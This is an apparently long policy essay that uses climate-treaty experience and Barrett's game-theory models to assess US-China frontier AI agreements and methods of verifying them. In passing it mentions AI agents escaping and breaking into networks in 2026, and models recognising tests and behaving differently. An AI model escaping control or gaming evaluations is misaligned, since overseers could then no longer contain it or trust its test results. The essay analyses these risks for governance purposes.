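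Under these understandings, each side promised mostly what it already wanted to do. China had severe air pollution and a growing solar industry, and Obama had planned new rules for power stations. Neither government could punish the other for missing a target. China and the United States could do the same for AI if each announced, on the same day, its own rules for testing models, without negotiating a common text. This would be fairly easy to arrange, but also fairly easy for a later US president to abandon.

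### The American withdrawal

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Its first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, and it rejoined under President Biden in February 2021. President Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and *United States of America* (2025), the United Nations' formal notification to other parties, lists the departure date as 27 January 2026.

Trump is also withdrawing the United States from the 1992 convention, which no country has left before. According to the United Nations' *United States of America* (2026), the United States gave formal notice on 27 February 2026 and will leave a year later. As of early December 2026, it is outside the Paris Agreement but still a party to the convention. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, and Freedman and colleagues say it is legally unclear whether a president can leave without the Senate's consent. Only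 parties to the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a future president would probably have to rejoin the convention before rejoining the agreement.

The climate regime has survived so far. Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026) reports that André Corrêa do Lago, president of the 2025 UN climate conference, said on 12 November that no country other than the United States had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the convention. The United States sent no official delegation to the 2026 conference in Turkey. Reuters' *US Democrats raise hopes of climate comeback at COP31 despite Trump stance* reports that Democratic politicians went anyway and promised that their country would return. One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, admitted that they had told partners after Trump's first term that it "would not happen again".

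A climate agreement among nearly 200 countries can continue after one of them leaves, even one as large as the United States. An AI agreement between just the United States and China would end as soon as either left, so American unreliability would matter more for AI than it has for the climate.

### How many countries would join?

*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) models a treaty that no country has to join. Suppose 100 identical countries each decide whether to cut their emissions. A cut costs the country that makes it 2.5 and brings a benefit of 1 to every country, including that one. A country acting alone would lose 1.5, so without a treaty nobody cuts. If all 100 cut their emissions, each would gain 100 − 2.5 = 97.5.

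Countries first decide whether to join the treaty. The members then decide together whether to cut emissions, and they all follow that decision. Outsiders do what is best for themselves, which is never to cut. The table gives the payoffs if the members cut.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 100 | 97.5 | no outsiders |

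Two members would lose by cutting emissions, so they would agree to do nothing. Three members would gain, and none would have a reason to leave, because the other two would then stop cutting and everyone would get zero. A fourth country would not join, because it would get 1.5 as a member and already gets 3 as an outsider. The treaty therefore settles at three members, the smallest whole number above c/b. The world gains 292.5 in total, 3 per cent of the 9,750 it could have gained.

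Barrett found that such treaties attract the most members when they achieve the least. If a cut cost 99.5 instead of 2.5, cutting would be worthwhile only if all 100 countries joined, so none would leave, but each would gain only 0.5.

The same reasoning bears on why countries usually obey treaties even though penalties are rare. Barrett cites the view of George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom that compliance is high because governments avoid agreements that would require them to do much. The AI declarations from Bletchley Park and New Delhi are similarly undemanding, since a government could sign either without changing its plans.

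Karp and Simon dispute how general the pessimistic result is. It depends on particular formulas for costs and benefits, and with other formulas a large group of countries can hold together even when there is much to gain from cooperating. The exact figure of three members therefore deserves less weight than the underlying incentive to stay outside a treaty and benefit from it without taking on its obligations.

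### Two states

A treaty on frontier AI would have far fewer potential members than a climate agreement. Suppose there are only two states, and a state that takes care in development lowers its own payoff by c = 1.5 but still gives each state b = 1. A state that took care alone would lose 0.5, while two careful states would get 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 each. If either left the treaty, the other would stop taking care and both would get zero, so both join and stay.

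This holds for any two identical states in Barrett's model, as long as taking care is worthwhile if both do it but not if only one does. With 100 countries, a fourth country can rely on three others to cut emissions, but with only two, neither can rely on the other to act alone. If the model described AI well, the United States and China would need little more than a treaty and a habit of keeping treaties to cooperate.

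The model omits concern for relative gains. That concern does no harm when both states gain equally. But suppose care lowers the leading state's payoff by 1.8, because that state gives up more of its lead, and the trailing state's by 1.2. The leader then gains a net 0.2 from the treaty and its rival gains 0.8. If the leader subtracts w times its rival's gain from its own, it values the treaty at 0.2 − 0.8w, so it refuses to join once w is above 1/4. A side payment could correct the imbalance, but only if the leader expected to receive it.

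The model also leaves out any private profit from breaking the agreement. A country that secretly burns more coal saves some money, but it doesn't acquire a technology that its rivals lack. In the earlier case, care costs both states 1.5 and the agreement is worth 0.5 a year to each. If one state secretly stops taking care, it gets 1 in the first year, because it benefits from the other's care without the cost of its own. If the other state discovers this after a year and stops too, the first state gets nothing more. Cheating is then the better choice only if the agreement would have lasted less than two years anyway. But if the year's head start also brought profits or military advantages worth 10, keeping the agreement would be the better choice only if it would then last more than 22 years.

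In Barrett's theory, a treaty that deters countries from leaving also deters them from cheating, because the worst penalty the others can impose for either is to stop cooperating. This works when everyone can see a breach immediately. For AI, compliance may be harder to secure than participation, since two states might find it fairly easy to sign an agreement but much harder to be sure that the other is keeping it.

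### Catastrophic thresholds

Both models so far assume that each extra unit of care reduces the danger a little. But some dangers have a threshold beyond which something terrible happens, as when warming makes an ice sheet collapse. Barrett (2013) showed in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that such a threshold can make cooperation much easier. If countries know where the threshold is and greatly fear crossing it, each has a reason to contribute even without the threat of a penalty, because it doesn't want its missing contribution to cause the catastrophe.

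*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with groups of volunteers. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be made no difference, but cooperation collapsed when people did not know where the threshold was. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) then measured how much uncertainty about the threshold it takes to make cooperation collapse.

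The experiment involved 500 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to 20 poker chips, which represented cuts in emissions. The first ten cost 10 cents each and the other ten €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member of the group, whoever had bought it. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying any chips, the students announced a target for the group and a personal pledge, neither of them binding.

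In some groups the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In others the students knew only a range with an average of 150, and a computerised spinning wheel chose the threshold from that range after everyone had contributed.

| Threshold | Result for the ten groups | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it; the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
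| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | One group reduced the risk slightly; the others not at all | 18% |

The students' incentives explain the sudden collapse between the second and third rows. Suppose everyone else has contributed their share of what complete safety requires, and one student is deciding whether to keep a €1 chip. Keeping it gains her 95 cents, because contributing it would have returned 5 cents to her. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, one missing chip raises the risk of catastrophe by a tenth, which costs her €1.50 on average, so she contributes. If it lies between 140 and 160, the risk rises by only a twentieth, which costs her 75 cents on average, so she keeps the chip. Keeping it becomes worthwhile once the range is wider than about 16 chips. Even with the widest range, every student would have been €14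 better off if all of them had contributed everything than if nobody had contributed.

Knowing the threshold isn't always enough. Barrett's 2013 paper describes an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues in which students in groups of six received €40 each, and each group had to contribute €120 in total. If a group failed, its members had a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest of their money. Half of the ten groups failed, and Barrett thinks the main reason was that the students could not talk to each other. This supports having diplomatic channels even when both sides agree about the danger.

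### Does anyone know where the threshold for AI is?

Frontier AI is much closer to the widest range in the experiment than to the known threshold. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before its developers permanently lose control of it, and some researchers doubt that such a point exists. Legal duties under the European Union's AI Act begin at 10²⁵ operations, but the danger is not known to rise sharply there. The escapes of AI agents in 2026 revealed little about how far away an irreversible failure might be.

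Governments could still agree on a red line of their own, such as the ban on AI systems copying themselves without human approval that Chinese and Western scientists proposed in Beijing in 2024. Everyone would then know what counts as a breach. But a state that crosses the line may suffer no harm and may even gain, so the agreement would need enforcement that a known physical threshold would not.

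The experiment is less discouraging if the catastrophe is bad enough, because the width of the range that people can tolerate rises in proportion to their loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the dividing line would have been a width of about 158 chips, and by the same reasoning even the groups facing a range of 100 to 200 should have been able to cooperate. A government that expects an AI catastrophe to be vastly worse than the cost of restraint might therefore hold back without knowing where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large, and the argument fails if only one of the two governments expects such a catastrophe.

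Better science could also narrow the range. But Barrett and Dannenberg caution that early warnings of a climate tipping point may come too late to act on, be false, or never come. Tests of AI models can fail in the same ways, particularly when a model can recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### The trade ban in the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the main example of an environmental treaty in which penalties helped. It phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop selling CFCs to them in 1993. Nearly every country joined, and the most harmful substances have largely gone out of use.

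The ban worked partly because outsiders lost more as membership grew. In the earlier example, each of the 100 countries gains 1.5 by staying out and letting others make the cuts. Suppose members restrict trade with outsiders, and each broken trading relationship costs both countries 0.05. A country that joins regains trade with members but loses it with outsiders, so joining is worthwhile only if at least 65 of the other 99 countries are already members. Countries leave the treaty if membership is below that threshold and want to join if it is above. If the restrictions hurt only outsiders, 30 other members would be enough.

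Montreal's negotiators dealt with this problem by delaying the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the harmful chemicals, had ratified it. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) cites later research finding that early members did lead others to join. The trade ban also covered only these chemicals and related products, so it cost members little to impose. It stopped companies from moving their factories to countries outside the treaty.

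The conditions were unusually good in other ways. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* mentions the strong scientific consensus, the availability of reasonable substitutes for CFCs, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. According to Barrett, the industrial countries would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no one else did. Poorer countries received extra time and money. In 1990, members agreed on a fund of $160 million that would grow to $240 million if China and India joined, and both did within two years. So the trade ban helped to complete an agreement that the most important countries already wanted.

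Barrett and Dannenberg also tested trade penalties in the laboratory. When any single player could link trade to contributions, groups tried linking more often but coordinated less successfully than when the link needed enough votes to take effect. Groups did better overall under the voting rule. In their model, penalties are riskier if the penalized countries can retaliate.

For frontier AI, the main difficulty is retaliation. China can respond to a chip ban by withholding minerals, and with only two leading powers, there is no large group of earlier members to put pressure on either one to join. The approach looks more promising for other countries. If the United States, China and the European Union sold chips and AI services only to states that applied agreed standards, smaller states would have a strong reason to join, much as they did with the agreement on CFCs. But the United States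 and China would have to agree first.

### Similarities and differences

| | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Main actors | Nearly 200 states and most of the world's industries | Two leading states and a small number of companies |
| Speed | Gases build up over decades | Developers release major new models every few months |
| Who bears the harm | Everyone, but often not those who caused most of it | Potentially anyone, including the developer's own country |
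| Military value of what states give up | Usually small | Possibly very large |
| Agreement on the science | Strong on causes, weaker on thresholds | Weak on how likely a catastrophe is |

Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* argues that regulating AI internationally is similar enough to regulating climate change for negotiators to learn from climate treaties. *Governing the Unprecedented Climate Lessons to AI Safety* argues that in both cases governments have to act before they know all the facts, struggle to coordinate, and may see harm grow faster than their institutions can learn. Pandemics and financial crises also share these similarities, so they don't show which features of a climate treaty would suit AI.

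Critics stress the difference in speed most. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (act65, 2025), a blogger's essay, argues that most coordination problems become easier as the damage becomes visible, while a race to artificial general intelligence offers a huge reward for defecting and little time to learn. The events of 2026 weaken this argument somewhat, because the break-ins by AI agents were a visible consequence and the United States and China agreed within months to set up an incident channel. Still, climate negotiators took 23 years to get from the text of the 1992 convention to that of the Paris Agreement, and a five-year pledge cycle like the Paris Agreement's would span about ten major releases by a developer such as Moonshot.

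The distribution of harm favours cooperation more on AI than on climate. Low-lying islands suffer from emissions they did not produce, and the largest emitters can pass much of the damage to other countries and later generations. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) observes that a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, including the city where its developers live. In Barrett's terms, a state that takes precautions against AI harm keeps more of the benefit. If that benefit outweighed the burden, each state would take precautions without a treaty, as the industrial countries would have cut CFCs without one.

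Military value makes limits on AI harder to agree on than limits on emissions. A country can replace its coal-fired power stations without weakening its army, but a limit on AI training might keep it from developing better cyberweapons or intelligence analysis. Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that no large AI power has a meaningful incentive to propose terms the others could accept, and that the United States in particular needs little from other countries. This argument is convincing for limits on training, but it applies less to warnings about AI incidents, which the United States does want from China.

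Climate scientists had a large advantage in the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed the evidence for governments since 1988. Several people proposed an equivalent for AI in 2023, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the search for a single institution to govern AI had faded by the following spring. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) said there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Evidence of dangerous capabilities has grown a great deal since then, and the UN's scientific panel on AI now does some of what the IPCC does for the climate. But scientific agreement has not stopped emissions from rising, and the United States announced in January 2026 that it was leaving the IPCC.

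*Notes from the other existential risk*, written from the viewpoint of climate policy, argues that a country that is not a natural ally, such as China, can still act constructively, but that nobody should trust China without verification. China's climate policy also helped it sell solar panels, batteries and electric cars abroad. Safety testing offers its AI companies no comparable market, so commercial interest will do less to keep China in an AI agreement.

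The comparison with climate agreements fits some commitments better than others. Common release standards look most like climate policy, because a developer whose government refuses to join can benefit from other countries' caution while selling its own untested models. Secure test environments are closer to the Montreal Protocol on CFCs, since they protect the country that pays for them and governments can start without waiting for an agreement. Nuclear arms treaties are a better guide to limits on training than the Paris Agreement or the Montreal Protocol, because each side would be giving up something it might otherwise use against the other.

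## Why are AI commitments harder to check than emissions cuts?

Barrett's treaty model assumes that everyone sees a breach immediately. Environmental monitoring is slower and patchier, but a factory that makes a banned gas releases some of it into air that other countries can sample. Training a banned AI model releases nothing comparable. Outsiders can often see a company's equipment, but it looks much the same whether the company is keeping a commitment or breaking it.

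### The CFC-11 breach

The Montreal Protocol phased out CFC-11, a gas that manufacturers used mostly to make insulating foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the treaty required all of them to stop by 2010. Old foam leaks the gas for decades, so scientists expected emissions to fall slowly.

However, Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air fell only about half as fast after 2012 as before. The difference in concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had grown by 50 per cent, which pointed to a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, autumn air with extra CFC-11 now also carried more of other industrial gases that come largely from eastern Asia. A simple model of the atmosphere implied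 that emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000, or about 25 per cent. More detailed models suggested that changes in air circulation could explain up to half of this rise. Montzka and colleagues concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it.

Locating the main source took another year. Stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan measure the gas often enough to catch individual plumes of polluted air, which researchers can trace to their origin using wind data. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby, Sunyoung Park and colleagues reported that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of the global rise, mainly in Shandong and Hebei provinces. The University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* explains that the study could not show which industry was responsible, although the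 Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the New York Times had already pointed to Chinese foam makers.

Emissions then fell quickly. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), from the US government's ocean and atmosphere agency, gives these estimates in tonnes a year:

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
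| 2014–2017 (for the world, 2014–2018) | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

CIRES, a research institute in Colorado, describes the episode as the first known substantive violation of the Montreal Protocol. The world learned of the rise in emissions about five years after it began, and learned which region was the main source about a year later. The papers confirming that emissions had fallen appeared in February 2021.

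The size of the violation is still in dispute. Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies in 2018 and found ten small operations using CFC-11. They seized 29.9 tonnes of the illegal gas, a tiny amount compared with the thousands of tonnes a year at issue. Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise*, argue that old foam was releasing more than earlier studies assumed, so there may have been less secret production. But even their upper estimate for emissions without secret production, 56,000 tonnes a year, is below the 69,000 suggested by air measurements. Old foam also doesn't easily explain why emissions dropped so sharply after the discovery. According to NOAA, two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 rose and fell in eastern China at about the same time, which is hard to explain without new production.

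### A gap that remains unexplained

CFC-11 was a fairly easy case. A similar discrepancy has lasted since 2015 over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make the refrigerant HCFC-22. By the end of 2023, every country that reported making HCFC-22 had accepted a duty to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable.

*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) uses air measurements to calculate that the world emitted about 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023. All known sources should have released between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes. Either factories are destroying less HFC-23 than governments report, or there is a source that nobody has identified or properly counted.

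Regional measurements account for only 43 per cent of the total. They put emissions from eastern China at 5,600 tonnes, while China reported 900 for the whole country. There are no comparable estimates since 2019 for the United States, India, Russia, Mexico or Argentina, which also produce the gas. Scientists therefore know that the reported figures are wrong, but not who is responsible for much of the error. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) shows that governments were still discussing how to improve regional monitoring.

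### Inventories and satellites

The main greenhouse gases are harder to monitor than CFC-11, because nature also releases and absorbs carbon dioxide and methane. Governments mostly calculate their emissions instead of measuring them. For example, they multiply the tonnes of coal burned by the carbon dioxide that a tonne normally produces. A mistake in either number carries over into the national total.

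Emissions data also arrive late. UNFCCC's *National greenhouse gas inventory data for the period 1990–2024* (2026), which the UN climate secretariat prepared for a meeting in November 2026, stops at 2024. Carbon Pulse's *Article 6 observers alarmed as missing BTRs delay corresponding adjustment* (2026) reported in June that dozens of governments had not submitted their first two-yearly reports under the Paris Agreement, with the second round due by 31 December. The United States missed the UN's April deadline for publishing its 2025 inventory, the first such failure in nearly 30 years. According to The Daily Climate's *Trump administration stalls climate pollution report as U.S. emissions progress slows*, the data became public because the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, obtained them under freedom of information law.

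Satellites provide a rough independent check on emissions. According to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *No sign that global energy-related methane emissions fell in 2025*, satellites covering wide areas detect only the largest methane plumes, while those that can find smaller leaks watch limited areas. MethaneSAT, a satellite built to detect methane, failed about a year after launch. Cloud over Venezuela and snow in Russia also limit what satellites can detect, according to the IEA's *Global Methane Tracker 2026*. It cites a satellite study that put methane from China's coal industry at about 14 million tonnes a year. China itself had reported 21 million, so a mismatch with satellite data doesn't always mean a government is hiding something. For carbon dioxide, the European Space Agency plans three satellites that could help check compliance with the Paris Agreement, with the first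 launch in late 2027.

Even a clear detection may change little. Bloomberg Government's *Polluters Are Starting to Heed to UN Methane Warnings* (2025) reports that a UN agency had sent more than 3,500 alerts about methane leaks to 33 countries since 2022. The response rate had risen from 1 per cent to 12 per cent in a year.

### What AI development leaves in view

A frontier developer needs many chips, and each sale leaves records with the manufacturer, the seller and often a customs office. The chips need buildings with large cooling systems and electrical substations, which satellites can photograph during construction. The local power company knows how much electricity the site uses and may notice a training run, because thousands of chips pause at the same time. When Meta trained its Llama 3 models, it found that the site's power demand could jump or drop by tens of megawatts at once.

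Staff also leave traces when they publish papers, change jobs and talk to friends. A company that suddenly hires hundreds of chip engineers is probably planning a new project. This evidence is useful but unreliable, particularly when the state runs the project. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then employed tens of thousands of people in a secret programme to make them. Western governments learned how large it was mainly from a scientist who defected in 1989.

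Outsiders can learn more from a published model than from any photograph, because anyone can test it. If the developer also releases the weights, they can estimate part of the compute used to make it. Training an ordinary language model takes about six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) per token (a piece of text about the length of a short word). The Chinese company DeepSeek said in 2024 that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and had trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two figures by six gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm the number of parameters, but has to trust DeepSeek about the number of tokens.

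### What AI development hides

The same chips can train a model, answer customers' questions or forecast the weather. A steady power draw might suggest training, but an operator could mix several jobs or smooth the load with batteries. Training has also become more like answering customers' questions. A large part of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed, and much of that work consists of generating answers.

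A model's capabilities are even harder to observe than the purpose of a computation. An engineer who knows how much coal a power station will burn can estimate roughly how much carbon dioxide it will emit, but nobody can predict as reliably what a model will be able to do from the compute used to train it. Testers need access to the model, and even then they may underestimate what it can do. Its capabilities can also improve without another large training run, for example when a developer gives it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

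Weights are the easiest thing to hide. At one byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up about a terabyte and fits on an inexpensive portable drive, whereas the CFC-11 makers had to move thousands of tonnes of chemicals. Copying a model also leaves the original unchanged, so a government could delete a forbidden model in front of foreign witnesses and keep a second copy in another city without the witnesses being able to tell.

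Even a promise to warn about incidents is hard to check. If an escaped AI agent enters a foreign network and the responsible government says nothing, the victim has to discover the intrusion and then prove where it came from.

### A training run that gets smaller

Suppose two states agree to train no model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations or more, and one of them secretly does so over ninety days. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of its full speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.1 × 10²¹ in ninety days, so the run needs about 161,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment, they draw about 225 megawatts, as much as nearly 190,000 average American homes. That would be difficult to hide from a power company or from satellite imagery.

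Now suppose researchers find methods that are ten times more efficient. The same model needs only 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

| | Original methods | Ten times more efficient |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Chips for 90 days | About 161,000 | About 16,000 |
| Power | About 225 MW | About 22 MW |

A 22-megawatt data centre is unremarkable. A developer could also use 4,000 chips for a year, or newer chips that do more work for the same electricity. This smaller run would need about 6 per cent of the chips that smugglers obtained in 2026, by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

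The developer would no longer be breaking the agreement, because it would be far below the limit. If it used the full permitted amount with the new methods, it could train a model that would once have taken nearly 5 × 10²⁷ operations. A fixed compute limit therefore becomes less protective every year, even if both states obey it. The parties could lower the limit as methods improve, but a limit of 5 × 10²⁵ would require them to monitor much smaller data centres, including many owned by universities and ordinary businesses. They could instead define the limit by tested capability, but outsiders can't see that from a satellite.

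It is uncertain how long a tenfold improvement in efficiency takes. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a tenfold gain would take a little over two years. The paper's range of 5 to 14 months per halving implies 17 months to almost four years. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, Dario Amodei guessed that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would mean 20 months. These estimates rest mostly on older models, and the pace may have changed since AI systems began to do much of the programming at AI companies.

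A secret project may benefit less than these averages suggest. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found much slower progress for small models, because some of the most important improvements help mainly at large scale. That might keep the limit useful for longer, but not permanently. Distillation weakens the limit further by saving compute.

### The cost of finding out late

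Late detection is tolerable for most emissions because the harm builds up slowly. Suppose a country that produces a tenth of the world's emissions secretly emits 10 per cent more than it promised, and nobody notices for five years. The total excess equals 5 per cent of one year's global emissions. Some of that carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries, but no single year of cheating determines how much the planet warms. NOAA expected the CFC-11 breach to add less than 2.5 per cent to the chlorine that long-lived gases put into the atmosphere, as long as emissions stayed down.

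A forbidden training run may be over in 90 days. If monitors had a 10 per cent chance of spotting a breach each month, they would almost certainly catch a factory that broke the rules for five years, but they would catch only 27 per cent of three-month training runs before they finished. To catch 90 per cent of those runs, monitors would need a better than even chance of spotting a breach each month. They would have longer if the cheat first had to build a data centre, but not if it used an existing one.

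A trained model also remains usable after the run that produced it is discovered. Closing a chemical plant stops the emissions from production, but shutting down a data centre doesn't disable a model already trained there. While the two governments are still arguing about the evidence, the model might be used to find weaknesses in a rival's networks or to speed up research on its successor.

One breach would not necessarily be decisive. By the rough calculation used earlier for the American lead, doubling a developer's compute is worth about three months, which a rival can often make up. A breach is most dangerous if AI systems are close to improving themselves with little human help, or if a small lead would be enough to disable an opponent's defences. Governments that doubt both possibilities can accept slower monitoring. A model also needs chips to run, so a state that has copied the weights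 but lacks compute can't use them on a large scale.

### Few companies and one chip supply chain

Many people think AI should be easier to monitor than greenhouse gases because it depends on a few companies, while emissions come from millions of vehicles, farms and factories. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Perhaps a dozen companies train frontier models. A few accountants could in principle track the most powerful chips from the factory to the data centre, whereas Chinese officials looking for CFC-11 had to visit more than a thousand firms.

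This argument is largely right about chips and buildings. But monitors of greenhouse gases don't have to find every emitter, because the atmosphere mixes the gases and a few stations can measure the total. No similar measurement exists for the world's computing. Analysts piece together China's compute from several sources, and the 2026 estimates from ChinaTalk and the Institute for Progress differ by 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Some of that difference is real growth, but a tenth of the difference would be enough for the larger run in the example, or for 11 of the smaller ones.

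The single supply chain is also splitting. China's own factories are producing more AI chips, and neither TSMC nor Nvidia has records of where those go. Export controls give Chinese developers a reason to buy at home and to conceal what they obtain abroad. So although the controls now keep track of chips, they may make a later agreement harder to check.

Having few AI companies to check helps only if their government wants to catch violations. China had little to gain from letting foam makers break the ozone treaty, and its inspectors closed some of the illegal plants. A government that saw a banned AI model as a military asset might instead order the company to keep quiet and supply its electricity from a military base.

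The strength of the objection therefore depends on what the parties promise. Satellites could check a ban on new data centres above 200 megawatts fairly well, probably better than they can now check a country's methane emissions. But outsiders could check how a state uses its existing data centres only if that state gave them records and access.

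## What could hostile states verify about each other's AI development?

Researchers have proposed ways for a state to show a rival what its data centres are doing without revealing its secrets. Spying, counting chips and interviewing staff are well-established methods. Most methods that could show what a computation was for are still designs or small trials, and sanctions make several of them harder to build.

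### What an inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides verification into four parts. An inspecting state has to check that its rival has no large undeclared groups of chips, that the declared chips do no undeclared work, that each declared job took place as described, and that the resulting models comply with the agreed rules. "Large" here means thousands of advanced chips working for several months, so the scheme does not cover smaller projects.

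A state that cheats carefully will breach whichever part of an agreement inspectors check worst. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of catching a breach in three parts but only a 20 per cent chance in the fourth, they would have about a 20 per cent chance of catching that state.

| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | New data centres, large purchases, sometimes secret plans | Nothing by consent, but spies can also steal models | In use |
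| Chip register | Who owns the chips and where they should be | The size and location of a state's compute | No international register; companies hold partial records |
| Location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | The position of each chip | Demonstrated, with some commercial use |
| On-site inspection | The number and type of chips, and signs of tampering | The layout and weak points of the site | Long used at nuclear sites, not for AI agreements |
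| Re-running records | Whether a declared job took place as described | Models, data and code, unless a protected computer does the work | Designed, with unsolved problems |
| Monitoring devices | Whether chips do more or different work than declared | Patterns of use, and a possible route for sabotage | Mostly designed |
| Security features inside chips | Which program ran on which data | Little if they work, a great deal if they fail | Commercial versions exist, but are probably too weak |
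| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects and false declarations | Whatever else the staff know | Used in other fields |

### Intelligence, registers and location checks

Arms-control specialists call satellites and other ways of watching a rival without its help "national technical means". *Verification methods for international AI agreements* distinguishes these from methods that need the rival's permission and methods that need special rules about hardware. The missile agreements of 1972 relied on national technical means, and each side promised not to interfere with the other's. A similar promise would be awkward for AI, because an intelligence agency that breaks into a developer's network to check compliance can also copy the developer's models, and no government would agree to allow that.

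A chip register would record each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Inspectors would need to check only a random sample. If a state had registered a million chips and secretly moved 2 per cent of them elsewhere, a check of 150 would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. But the check would not detect chips that never entered the register, and Baker and colleagues expect chips already in use to be difficult to trace. *Summary* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that studies how states could halt or limit AI development, also begins with locating the chips.

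Location checks could keep a register up to date. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes one popular method. A trusted server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with a coded proof of its identity. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore with a round trip of two milliseconds or less must be within 300 kilometres of it. That is consistent with a data centre in Johor, but a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

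The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't speed it up, so the chip can seem further away than it is but not nearer. This assumes that nobody has extracted the chip's secret key and put it in another device. A chip without a network connection can't reply, so inspectors would have to treat a long period without replies as a reason to visit. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100, but it doesn't show what a chip is computing.

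### Checks inside a data centre

Inspectors at a data centre could count chips, fit seals and cameras, and compare the building with its plans to look for hidden rooms, but they couldn't see what the servers were computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses similar inspection methods at nuclear sites, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's tools could guide AI verification.

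Inspectors could check a developer's account of how it trained a model by repeating parts of the computation. During training, the developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data and code used between them. Inspectors would then choose some of these intervals at random, rerun them and see whether they got nearly the same result. If the developer had falsified 5 per cent of 1,000 intervals, rerunning 50 would give inspectors a better than 90 per cent chance of finding a false one, using about a twentieth of the original computing. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might construct records that pass this test without having done the computation, and researchers have only partial defences against that.

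Even if the record of one job is accurate, the same chips may also have run an undeclared job. To detect that, inspectors need an independent measure of how much work the chips did. For example, sensors could record each server's power use, and inspectors could compare the total with what the declared jobs should have needed. This comparison is imprecise, and at a site with 161,000 chips, a 10 per cent margin of error would be enough to hide the smaller of the two training runs described earlier.

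Other devices could sample the data that chips send each other, which is more revealing than power use. But sampling all of it would require manufacturers to redesign some of the hardware that connects the chips. Precise monitoring might also require millions of devices, one for every chip.

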